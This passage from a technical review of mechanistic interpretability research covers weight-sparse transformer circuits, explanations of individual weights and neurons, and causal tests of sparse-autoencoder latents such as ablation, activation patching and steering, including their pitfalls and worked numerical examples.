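1. Give every node an on-off switch, called a mask. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads or writes one channel.
2. Hold each node that is off at its average activation over the training data.
3. Adjust the switches to reduce a combination of the error on the task and the number of nodes left on.
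4. Take the smallest set that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

Unlike an exact solver, this search can't prove that no smaller circuit exists, and it often left in a few nodes that made no difference.

The team measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes. They compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well, and the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Part of this difference comes from how they counted. If ten nodes take input from ten others in a dense model, all 100 weights between them are nonzero and count as edges, however small they are. The difference still matters because anyone trying to understand the circuit would have to consider all 100.

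The researchers also tested whether each circuit was sufficient and necessary for its task. The model could still do the task when they held everything outside the circuit at its average, so the circuit was sufficient. Performance dropped sharply when they held only the circuit's few nodes at their averages, so it was also necessary.

### How one model closes a string

The clearest example has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, so it needs to find the opening mark and identify its type.

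Two neurons in the first MLP layer encode the opening quotation mark for later steps. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects a quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so its sign indicates the type.

A later attention head, one unit of an attention layer, then copies the type to the end of the string. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value. The larger the product of the current token's query and an earlier token's key, the more of the earlier token's value the head copies. Here the detector supplies the key, the type supplies the value, and the query is roughly constant.

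For example, suppose the query is 5 and the key is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other tokens. The value at the opening mark is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one. The head gives each token a weight proportional to $e^{\text{query} \times \text{key}}$, so the opening mark gets $e^5/(e^5 + 20)$, or 88% of the total. If the other values are zero, the output is 0.88 after a double mark and −0.88 after a single one, and the sign of the output determines the closing mark.

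The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges, of which this circuit uses nine. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand the circuit by following those edges, without any examples of the task. They also used ordinary code to check the claim that the query is constant. Fixing the query at a constant raised the model's loss by about 18% as much as setting it to zero did, so treating it as constant is a fair approximation. Only some of the nodes have one clear meaning across all the training data.

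### A bracket counter and the error it implies

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. It works in three steps:

1. The token for an opening bracket sets three channels that mark it as a bracket.
2. An attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far and stores the result as the depth of the list.
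3. A second head compares the depth with a threshold, and the model writes two closing brackets if the depth is above it.

An average is an unreliable way to count opening brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give 2/20 = 0.1, and so does one among ten. The researchers therefore expected the model to close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did, even without any pruning. They also correctly expected unmatched brackets in an earlier comment to make it close a flat list with too many.

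These predictions are better evidence than the pruning tests because they concern inputs that were not used to find the circuit. Dense models of similar ability also made the long-list error. They may use the same kind of average, though the error could have another cause.

This circuit was harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. They also removed some seemingly redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate, and they warn that this can hide a node's other roles. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

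The third circuit they examined tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its value, and a later head uses that name to find the value. Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day of work, and the team had chosen them because they looked simple.

### A small circuit can leave something out

A circuit can pass both pruning tests and still be an incomplete account of the network. Suppose a positive score means a double quotation mark, a negative score means a single one, and the two marks are equally common. Neuron A contributes 2 when the mark is double and −2 when it is single, while neuron B contributes −1 when it is double and 1 when it is single. The network therefore scores 1 for double and −1 for single, and each neuron's average contribution is zero.

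A circuit with only neuron A gives a score of 2 or −2, so it does the task better than the network. Holding A at its average leaves only B, and every answer is wrong. A therefore passes the tests for sufficiency and necessity, but the circuit omits B, which opposes A on every input.

Gao and colleagues accept that holding nodes at their averages is an imperfect test. A method called causal scrubbing includes a stricter test, which lets the supposedly irrelevant nodes take any value they had during training. In early experiments, this test was much harder for their circuits to pass. They also rescaled and shifted each pruned circuit's output before scoring it, and they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

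An outside researcher, Drori, made the same kind of criticism in a 2026 post called "Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful". A circuit is unfaithful if it does the task differently from the full network. Circuits found in other kinds of models can have this problem too, but it matters more here because the small circuits are the main evidence for the method.

### Cost, scale and bridges to dense models

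Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors work on whole blocks of numbers, so they handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect it to close. They conclude that the method can't produce a frontier model or fully explain an existing one.

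The team also had trouble scaling past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. On harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions. The team wrote all 20 tasks by hand, and each was a short choice in Python, so the results provide little evidence about behaviour that takes many steps.

Researchers tried connecting a sparse model to an existing dense one through "bridges" to learn about dense models using fewer resources. Bridges are small maps, placed before each layer, that convert the activations of one model into those of the other. Training penalises inaccurate conversion, as well as differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other.

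In one test, the researchers gave both models a double-quoted string. They changed the sparse model's quotation-type channel to the value it has for a single-quoted string, used the bridge to convert that change, and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of a closing single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model treat `return True` like `while True` and write a colon, had a weaker effect.

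Gao and colleagues ran the tests on one four-layer dense model, using two channels they picked by hand. With the bridge, they evidently found a direction that affects the dense model's choice of quotation mark, but the dense model may compute that direction with a different circuit from the sparse model's. They call the results preliminary and suggest training bridged models on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception.

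### Explaining one weight at a time

Circuits explain what a weight does in one task, but the weight may do something else in another. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* therefore looked for descriptions that hold across all of a model's training data. It tested the OpenAI model, a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained on simple English stories, and the dense model Pythia-70M.

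For each sampled weight, the researchers set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote 100 short Python rules for recognising those places, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and measured two quantities:

- Recovery, the share of the damage that disappears when they restore the weight only where the rule applies.
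- Inverse, the share that disappears when they restore it only where the rule doesn't apply.

$$\text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\ 1 - \text{inverse})$$

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it where the rule applies reduces the rise to 0.0001, a recovery of 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else reduces the rise only to 0.0008, an inverse of 0.2. The score is then 0.8, above the required 0.75. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text, which excludes rules too broad to be explanatory.

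The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On one new slice of text | Reliably, over ten new slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two Drori models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The dense model's result falls most under the strictest test, so many of its apparent explanations were coincidences in the text. The sparse models' results fall too, by about half. The rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, though the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

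Weights with larger effects were easier to explain, and in the sparse models about a quarter of them passed the strictest test. One neuron that seemed to simply detect numbers had nine input weights, several of which responded separately to numbers with one, two or three digits.

The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. They also use only a few neighbouring tokens, and none expresses a condition such as "inside an open string". The method would therefore miss some of the roles that make circuits useful, and the true share of explainable weights could be higher.

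### Splitting the weights of an ordinary network

Another follow-up avoids training a sparse model at all. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, take a weight matrix $W$ from a finished dense network and approximate it by the product of two sparse matrices:

$$\min_{A,B}\ E\|hW - hAB\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|A\|_0 + \|B\|_0 \le K$$

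Here $h$ is an input to the matrix, $E$ is the average over sample text, and $K$ is the total number of nonzero entries allowed. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a new unit, which reads a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. A unit that reads three inputs and writes to four outputs has seven edges but contributes to 12 entries of the original matrix.

Choosing the entries of $A$ with $B$ fixed is a form of best subset selection, and so is choosing the entries of $B$ with $A$ fixed. The method alternates between these two problems, solving each approximately. It then ranks the units by their estimated effect on a task, keeps the top few, and tests them for sufficiency and necessity by holding units at their averages, much as Gao and colleagues did.

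Yan and colleagues compared their circuits mainly with those from transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and imitate what an MLP layer does. The tasks included choosing the right pronoun and working out which of two people a sentence refers to. For fairness, they compared circuits only when the replacements, before pruning, had nearly the same effect on the model's overall loss (within 0.001).

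Their method needed less than 1% of the data that the trained replacements used, and it typically reached the same sufficiency or necessity with fewer edges. This held for GPT-2 and for models with up to 27 billion parameters, far larger than any weight-sparse model so far.

Most of these tests replaced a single matrix and left the rest of the network dense. When the researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, the small errors added up, and they had to retrain the nonzero values. They mainly measured the number of edges and units, which doesn't establish that a person can tell what each unit does. Gao and colleagues likewise call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability.

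### Are ordinary neurons already readable?

All these methods assume that the neurons of ordinary networks are too tangled to study directly. Cammarata, who helped establish that view, argued against it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire on 15 October 2026. Cammarata claims that most neurons in modern networks have one understandable function.

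The standard example of a tangled neuron, from an image classifier, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V-shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to the face of a dobermann. Cammarata thinks most of the remaining tangled neurons branched into related meanings as they learned. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

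His main estimate is for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he treats the two signs, or poles, separately. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

Many readers compared the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's own project at OpenAI had found interpretable in 2023. The newsletter thezvi points out that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 1.7% came from GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, and from automated explanations made with the tools of the time. It also counted whole neurons, whereas the new audit counts a neuron's positive and negative poles separately. A neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated function when negative therefore counts as two clean poles in the new audit, even though the neuron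 has two meanings.

According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning. The model hasn't changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a different standard, or both. Cammarata says the numbers depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single thing.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of its examples still look to him like mixtures of meanings.

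Nanda also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it. In his example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects might help carry out a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron that recognises socks. Labelling each neuron correctly would not reveal that combination.

### Tests of the claim

The essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), uses measurements instead of a judgement about meaning. It examines a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

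They also had AI agents describe each neuron, then tested how well the description predicted the neuron's behaviour. Given the description, another language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to, so even a vague description could pass. In a harder test, they replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description. The simulated activations repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible replacement of this kind would.

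Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. They argue that a neuron's strong activations serve a few purposes and that a short description can cover them. This is a weaker claim than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests, but it is better supported.

The removal test covered one model, but *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous post, repeated it on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needs per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number rose about twentyfold, so a person following one prediction in a larger model has more neurons to examine.

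Part of the disagreement is about whether to judge a neuron by what activates it or by what it adds to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron that fires for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and John, the author of a Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron has two unrelated meanings, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

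Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still add one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others, so the figure doesn't show that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

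Even if most neurons are readable, sparse training may still make the connections between them easier to understand. A neuron in a dense model can have a clear role but thousands of input weights, and hardly any single weight in the small dense models had a reliable description. Explaining how a network computes its answer requires understanding the connections as well as the neurons.

The neurons alone may be enough for some practical purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text, with no training or labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

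## Whether selected features are causes of a network's output

A description that predicts when a neuron or latent fires doesn't show how the network uses that activation. Suppose a network stores the same concept in two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and its output is $2a_1$. A latent that reads only $a_2$ tracks the concept perfectly, but setting it to zero doesn't change the output, because no later layer uses $a_2$. Sparse probing and written descriptions test only whether a feature's activation tracks a concept, so a researcher has to change the feature during a run to find out whether it affects the output.

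### Three ways to change a feature

For a latent of a sparse autoencoder, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) gives the change as

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,z_k w_k$$

where $h$ is the network's original activations, $z_k$ is the latent's activation, $w_k$ is its direction in the decoder, and $\gamma$ is the factor that multiplies it. If $h$ is (4, 1), the latent's activation is 2 and its direction is (1, 0), then $\gamma = 0$ removes the latent and gives (2, 1), while $\gamma = 3$ triples it and gives (8, 1). With $\gamma = 1$ nothing changes. If the researcher gave the network the autoencoder's reconstruction instead, everything the autoencoder failed to rebuild would be missing too, and the output could change for that reason alone.

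Researchers mainly use three procedures:

- Ablation: run an input, replace the feature's activation with a fixed value such as zero or its average, and let the later layers finish the calculation.
- Activation patching: run two inputs that differ in one respect, copy the feature's activation from one run into the other, and compare the outputs.
- Steering: raise or lower the feature while the model writes, and check whether the text changes as intended.

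If ablation changes the output, the network needed the feature for that input, at least compared with the replacement value. Patching can test sufficiency as well, meaning whether one feature's value is enough to move the output when everything before it stays the same. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure this by the indirect effect:

$$\text{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

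$m$ is a number computed from the output, and the do-intervention sets the activation $a$ to its value in the other run. The paper's example compares "The teacher" with "The teachers", where $m$ is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". If $m$ is −3 for the singular sentence and rises to 1 when one latent takes its value from the plural sentence, the indirect effect is 4, and changing that latent alone is enough to make "are" more likely than "is".

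Steering gives weaker evidence about how the network normally works. It shows that raising a feature can produce a behaviour, but the network may usually produce that behaviour some other way.

### Backup paths and unnatural values

Ablation can miss a feature that has a backup. If a network's output is the larger of A and B, and both equal 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, while removing both brings it to 0. A researcher who tests one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters. Testing features in groups helps, but there are usually too many groups to try them all, as in best subset selection.

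Patching can also create combinations of activations that the network never produces. Suppose that a network's natural activations all lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is at a distance of 1.41. A neuron that fires only when the sum of the two numbers exceeds 1.5 never fires on natural inputs, but it fires on (1, 1). If that neuron pushes the output towards the expected answer, the researcher will attribute the answer to a mechanism that the network doesn't use on natural inputs.

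In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved that copying single coordinates eventually produces activations outside the natural range, for almost any shape of that range. They also found such shifts in three common methods, including reconstruction by sparse autoencoders. These shifts are often harmless, because later layers may not be affected by the part of the activations that became unnatural.

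Researchers need to know which pathway produced the answer to measure how often a shift misleads. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them. They then ran 1.4 million interventions. In one task, the model had to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

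The most vulnerable method was distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it gives the expected answer. When the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, they produced most of the effect in 81–100% of this method's successes on the pronoun task. Training favors any direction that gives the expected answer, so it tends to find such shortcuts.

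Measuring how far the patched activations are from natural ones did not solve the problem. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures were worse than chance at identifying the misleading successes, with AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags suspicious patches with a third measure, the Mahalanobis distance, which Liu and Chen found inconsistent across models and tasks. Liu and Chen's own check limits later neurons to the values they take in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the effect disappears. It worked well when individual neurons left their usual range (AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00), but was unreliable when only their combination was unusual.

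In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons with activations outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one search on subject–verb agreement, but the researchers had deliberately excluded from that search the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Misleading successes therefore seem rare in ordinary use, though the check would miss many that involve only unusual combinations of activations that are each within their usual range.

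### What a latent detects and what it promotes

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured separately how closely a latent follows the input and how strongly it affects the output. They first used a technique called the logit lens to list 20 tokens for each latent. To do this, they normalised the latent's decoder direction, multiplied it by the model's output weights, and took the highest-scoring tokens.

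The input score asks whether the same tokens also activate the latent:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

Here $\ell$ is the list and $T$ contains the token that activated the latent most in each of up to 100 sentences. If $T$ has 100 tokens and 82 of them are on the list, the score is 0.82.

The output score measures whether steering with the latent makes the listed tokens more likely:

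$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

$V$ is the model's vocabulary, and $r$ and $p$ are the rank and probability of the listed token that ranks highest in the model's predictions. The researchers calculated these values on the neutral prompt "In my experience," after raising the latent by ten times the largest latent activation. With a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, even a rank of 1,000 reduces $P$ by only 0.4%, so the score is nearly the same as the change in probability.

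In a sample of 100 latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models (2,600 from the 2-billion-parameter model and 4,200 from the 9-billion-parameter model), latents in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Latents in the last third tended to show the reverse, and those in between tended to score low on both. Few latents scored high on both.

The paper illustrates the difference with two latents. The first, in layer 8, fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it did not visibly change the continuation of "She saw a", and strong steering made the model repeat "school". The second, in layer 22, has "hair" and its variants on its list, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. The right amount of steering with it produced fluent text about a girl whose hair was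 a mess, but too much made the model repeat "hair".

The "primary" latent does affect the output, since the model behaved as if the previous word had been "primary", which is often followed by "school". The latent's output score is close to zero because "school" isn't one of its listed tokens. A latent with a low output score is therefore a poor tool for producing its listed tokens, but it may still affect the output.

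Selecting latents by output score improved steering. The researchers counted how many listed tokens appeared in each generated text of up to 20 tokens and averaged the counts over 50 prompts. The average rose from about 0.5–0.6 for all latents to 1.1–1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9, while removing latents at random made no significant difference. Part of the gain came from favouring later layers, where the average was already about 0.8. The output score and the success measure use the same list of tokens, so some agreement between them is built in.

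AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. Its score combines ratings of whether the generated text contains the concept, is fluent and follows the instructions. The table shows scores for the larger Gemma 2 model, with higher scores being better.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, AxBench's own result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
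| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA (trains a small set of extra weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Plain prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered latents with AxBench's original result. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the score was 86% higher at layer 20 and 21% higher at layer 31. AxBench pairs each concept with a particular latent, so filtering out a latent also removes its concept, and the removed concepts probably include some of the hardest to steer. Asking the model for the concept in the prompt still scored about twice as high.

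### Whether the top-ranked latents steer best

Many steering methods rank latents by a statistic, such as how much their average activation differs between desired and undesired texts, and keep the top $k$. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested four of these rankings with $k$ between 100 and 1,500. As $k$ increased, steering success usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, so the lower-ranked latents added little or made steering worse.

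They also kept the top 50 latents and replaced the next 50 with 50 drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150. In 32 runs, some of these sets steered better than the original top 100. This is only weak evidence that those sets are better, because the best of 32 noisy results will often beat a single result by luck.

The proposed improvement provides stronger evidence. An autoencoder often splits one concept among several latents with similar directions, some of which rank low. The method therefore takes the highest-ranked latents and adds their nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, with less weight. It raised the average success rate in all 24 comparisons on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, though half of the gains were about 1.2 percentage points or less. The largest gain was in making Llama's text less toxic, where success rose from 80.8% to 85.3%, compared with 62.8% without steering. The statistical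 rankings were evidently useful but missed some latents that help.

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, used a penalised regression similar to the lasso to find latents that distinguish civil from uncivil comments at city council meetings. They chose some of these by hand and steered the model with them. A latent scores higher when its effect increases in proportion to the steering and the text stays coherent. In the larger Gemma 2 model, the average score was 1.16 in an early layer, 4.20 in a middle one and 2.25 in a late one. Arad's output scores were highest in late layers, so the best layer to steer depends on what the researcher measures.

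Feldman and colleagues also warn that steering a model by raising one latent is likely to change other, correlated latents. If a model steered towards politeness also writes longer comments, a change in how people respond could be due to the length.

### Whether one latent has the same effect everywhere

A latent with a strong effect may still push the output in different directions in different texts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied this in Gemma-2-2B with three types of autoencoder. For tasks such as copying a word or applying a made-up rule, they selected latents that were active on at least 90% of the examples.

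On a task where the model has to find the label for a set of trigger words, removing nine selected latents together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing control sets of nine other latents with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The selected latents caused a larger drop than the average control in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, though the drops ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. Because the latents were removed in sets, these results don't show that each one is necessary.

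The researchers then removed one latent at a time in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If $\Delta_i$ is the vector of changes in context $i$, the average similarity over $n$ contexts is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne k}\cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

An average pairwise cosine near 1 means that the latent causes changes in nearly the same direction across contexts. If the changes in three contexts are instead (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), they are equally large, but their pairwise cosines are 0, 0 and −1, which average −0.33. Such a latent can't be used to steer the network reliably toward a single effect.

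Consistent effects were very rare. Of the 239 latents selected for copying, rules and similar tasks (counting a latent once for each task it was selected for), only three had effects in a single direction. This makes sense for copying, because a latent that helps the model copy "apple" in one text and "car" in another has to make different tokens more likely. Single directions were also rare among latents related to which country a city is in, although these might be expected to behave more uniformly. Only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data had effects in one direction, though in 14–36% of the 10,632, depending on the autoencoder, the effects stayed within a few directions.

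Those counts depend on the researchers' cut-offs, and most of the remaining latents either fitted none of the patterns they tested for or had effects spread over many directions. The researchers used one layer of one small model and at most 64 contexts per latent. Still, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with steering directions that don't come from autoencoders. The effects of these directions varied widely between examples and were sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

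*SharedSAE* (2026) concludes that the same latent has the same effect in different language models. It trains one autoencoder for four models and adds the same latent to each. For 280 chosen latents, it compares the tokens that the latent promotes in each model. A latent could pass this test and still have different effects in different texts.

### Circuits made of latents

Marks and colleagues combined these tests in March 2024 to trace how latents work together. Their method, sparse feature circuits, treats an autoencoder's latents as parts of the network, along with error nodes that hold what the autoencoder did not reconstruct. It estimates each part's indirect effect on a task, keeps the parts whose effects exceed a threshold, and does the same for the connections between them.

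Patching tens of thousands of latents one at a time would take too long, so the method estimates the effects from gradients:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

If the output measure $m$ rises by 0.5 for each unit of the activation $a$, and the patch lowers $a$ by 2, the estimated effect is −1. The estimate can be wrong when the output has levelled off. Suppose $m$ equals $a$ up to 1 and stays at 1 above that, and the patch takes $a$ from 3 to 0. The gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but the true effect is −1. Marks and colleagues mostly avoided this error by averaging gradients at ten points between the two activation values.

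They measured how much of the model's performance a circuit $C$ explains by holding everything outside it at its average:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every part set to its average. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance at choosing verbs that agree with their subjects, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half.

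This comparison favours the latents, because one error node can hold a whole vector of unexplained activations. Removing the error nodes from the model's main stream of activations severely damaged performance. The circuit that the researchers interpreted in detail had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it did not account for most of the behaviour.

In a more practical test, the researchers tried to repair a classifier. They trained it on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. A circuit for its decisions contained 67 latents. After looking at the texts that activated each latent and the tokens it affected, they judged 55 of the latents irrelevant to profession and set those to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

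| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Lowest accuracy in any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After removing 55 neurons, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

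Removing the latents nearly eliminated the dependence on gender, without using any examples of male nurses or female professors. A method based only on prediction couldn't have done this, because gender and profession were perfectly correlated in the training data. But the researchers had built the data and knew what to look for, the network was tiny, and there were only two professions.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, still presents this removal test as a way to reduce a model's reliance on spurious correlations. It also praises an automated version that finds circuits without constant human supervision, although Marks and colleagues had called evaluating those circuits an important open problem. Later work has raised the standard of proof. Gao and colleagues built sparse connections into the network itself and tested whether their circuits were necessary.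 Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random autoencoders can match trained ones on causal editing, so a circuit made of latents now needs to be compared with one made from such an autoencoder.

### A cause inside the network and an error about the world

Removing the gender latents changed the classifier's decisions, so the latents were causes of those decisions. But a person's gender does not cause them to be a nurse, and in the balanced data gender carried no information about profession. The comment filter that treated "christianity" as evidence against toxicity had the same kind of flaw.

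Suppose the pneumonia researchers had found a latent for asthma in one of their neural networks. If ablating it raised the predicted risk of patients with asthma, that would show that the network relied on asthma to lower their predicted risk. It wouldn't show that asthma protects anyone, and no experiment on the network could reveal that intensive care had protected these patients.

Feldman and colleagues face the same gap when they steer a model to write more civil comments. Changing the latent changes the text, but this does not show whether the new text affects its readers. To test that, they propose showing the texts to randomly chosen people.

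Intervening on a network also can't distinguish valid associations from false ones, because both change the output in the same way. Marks and colleagues could tell them apart only because they could interpret the latents and knew that the classifier was supposed to identify professions.
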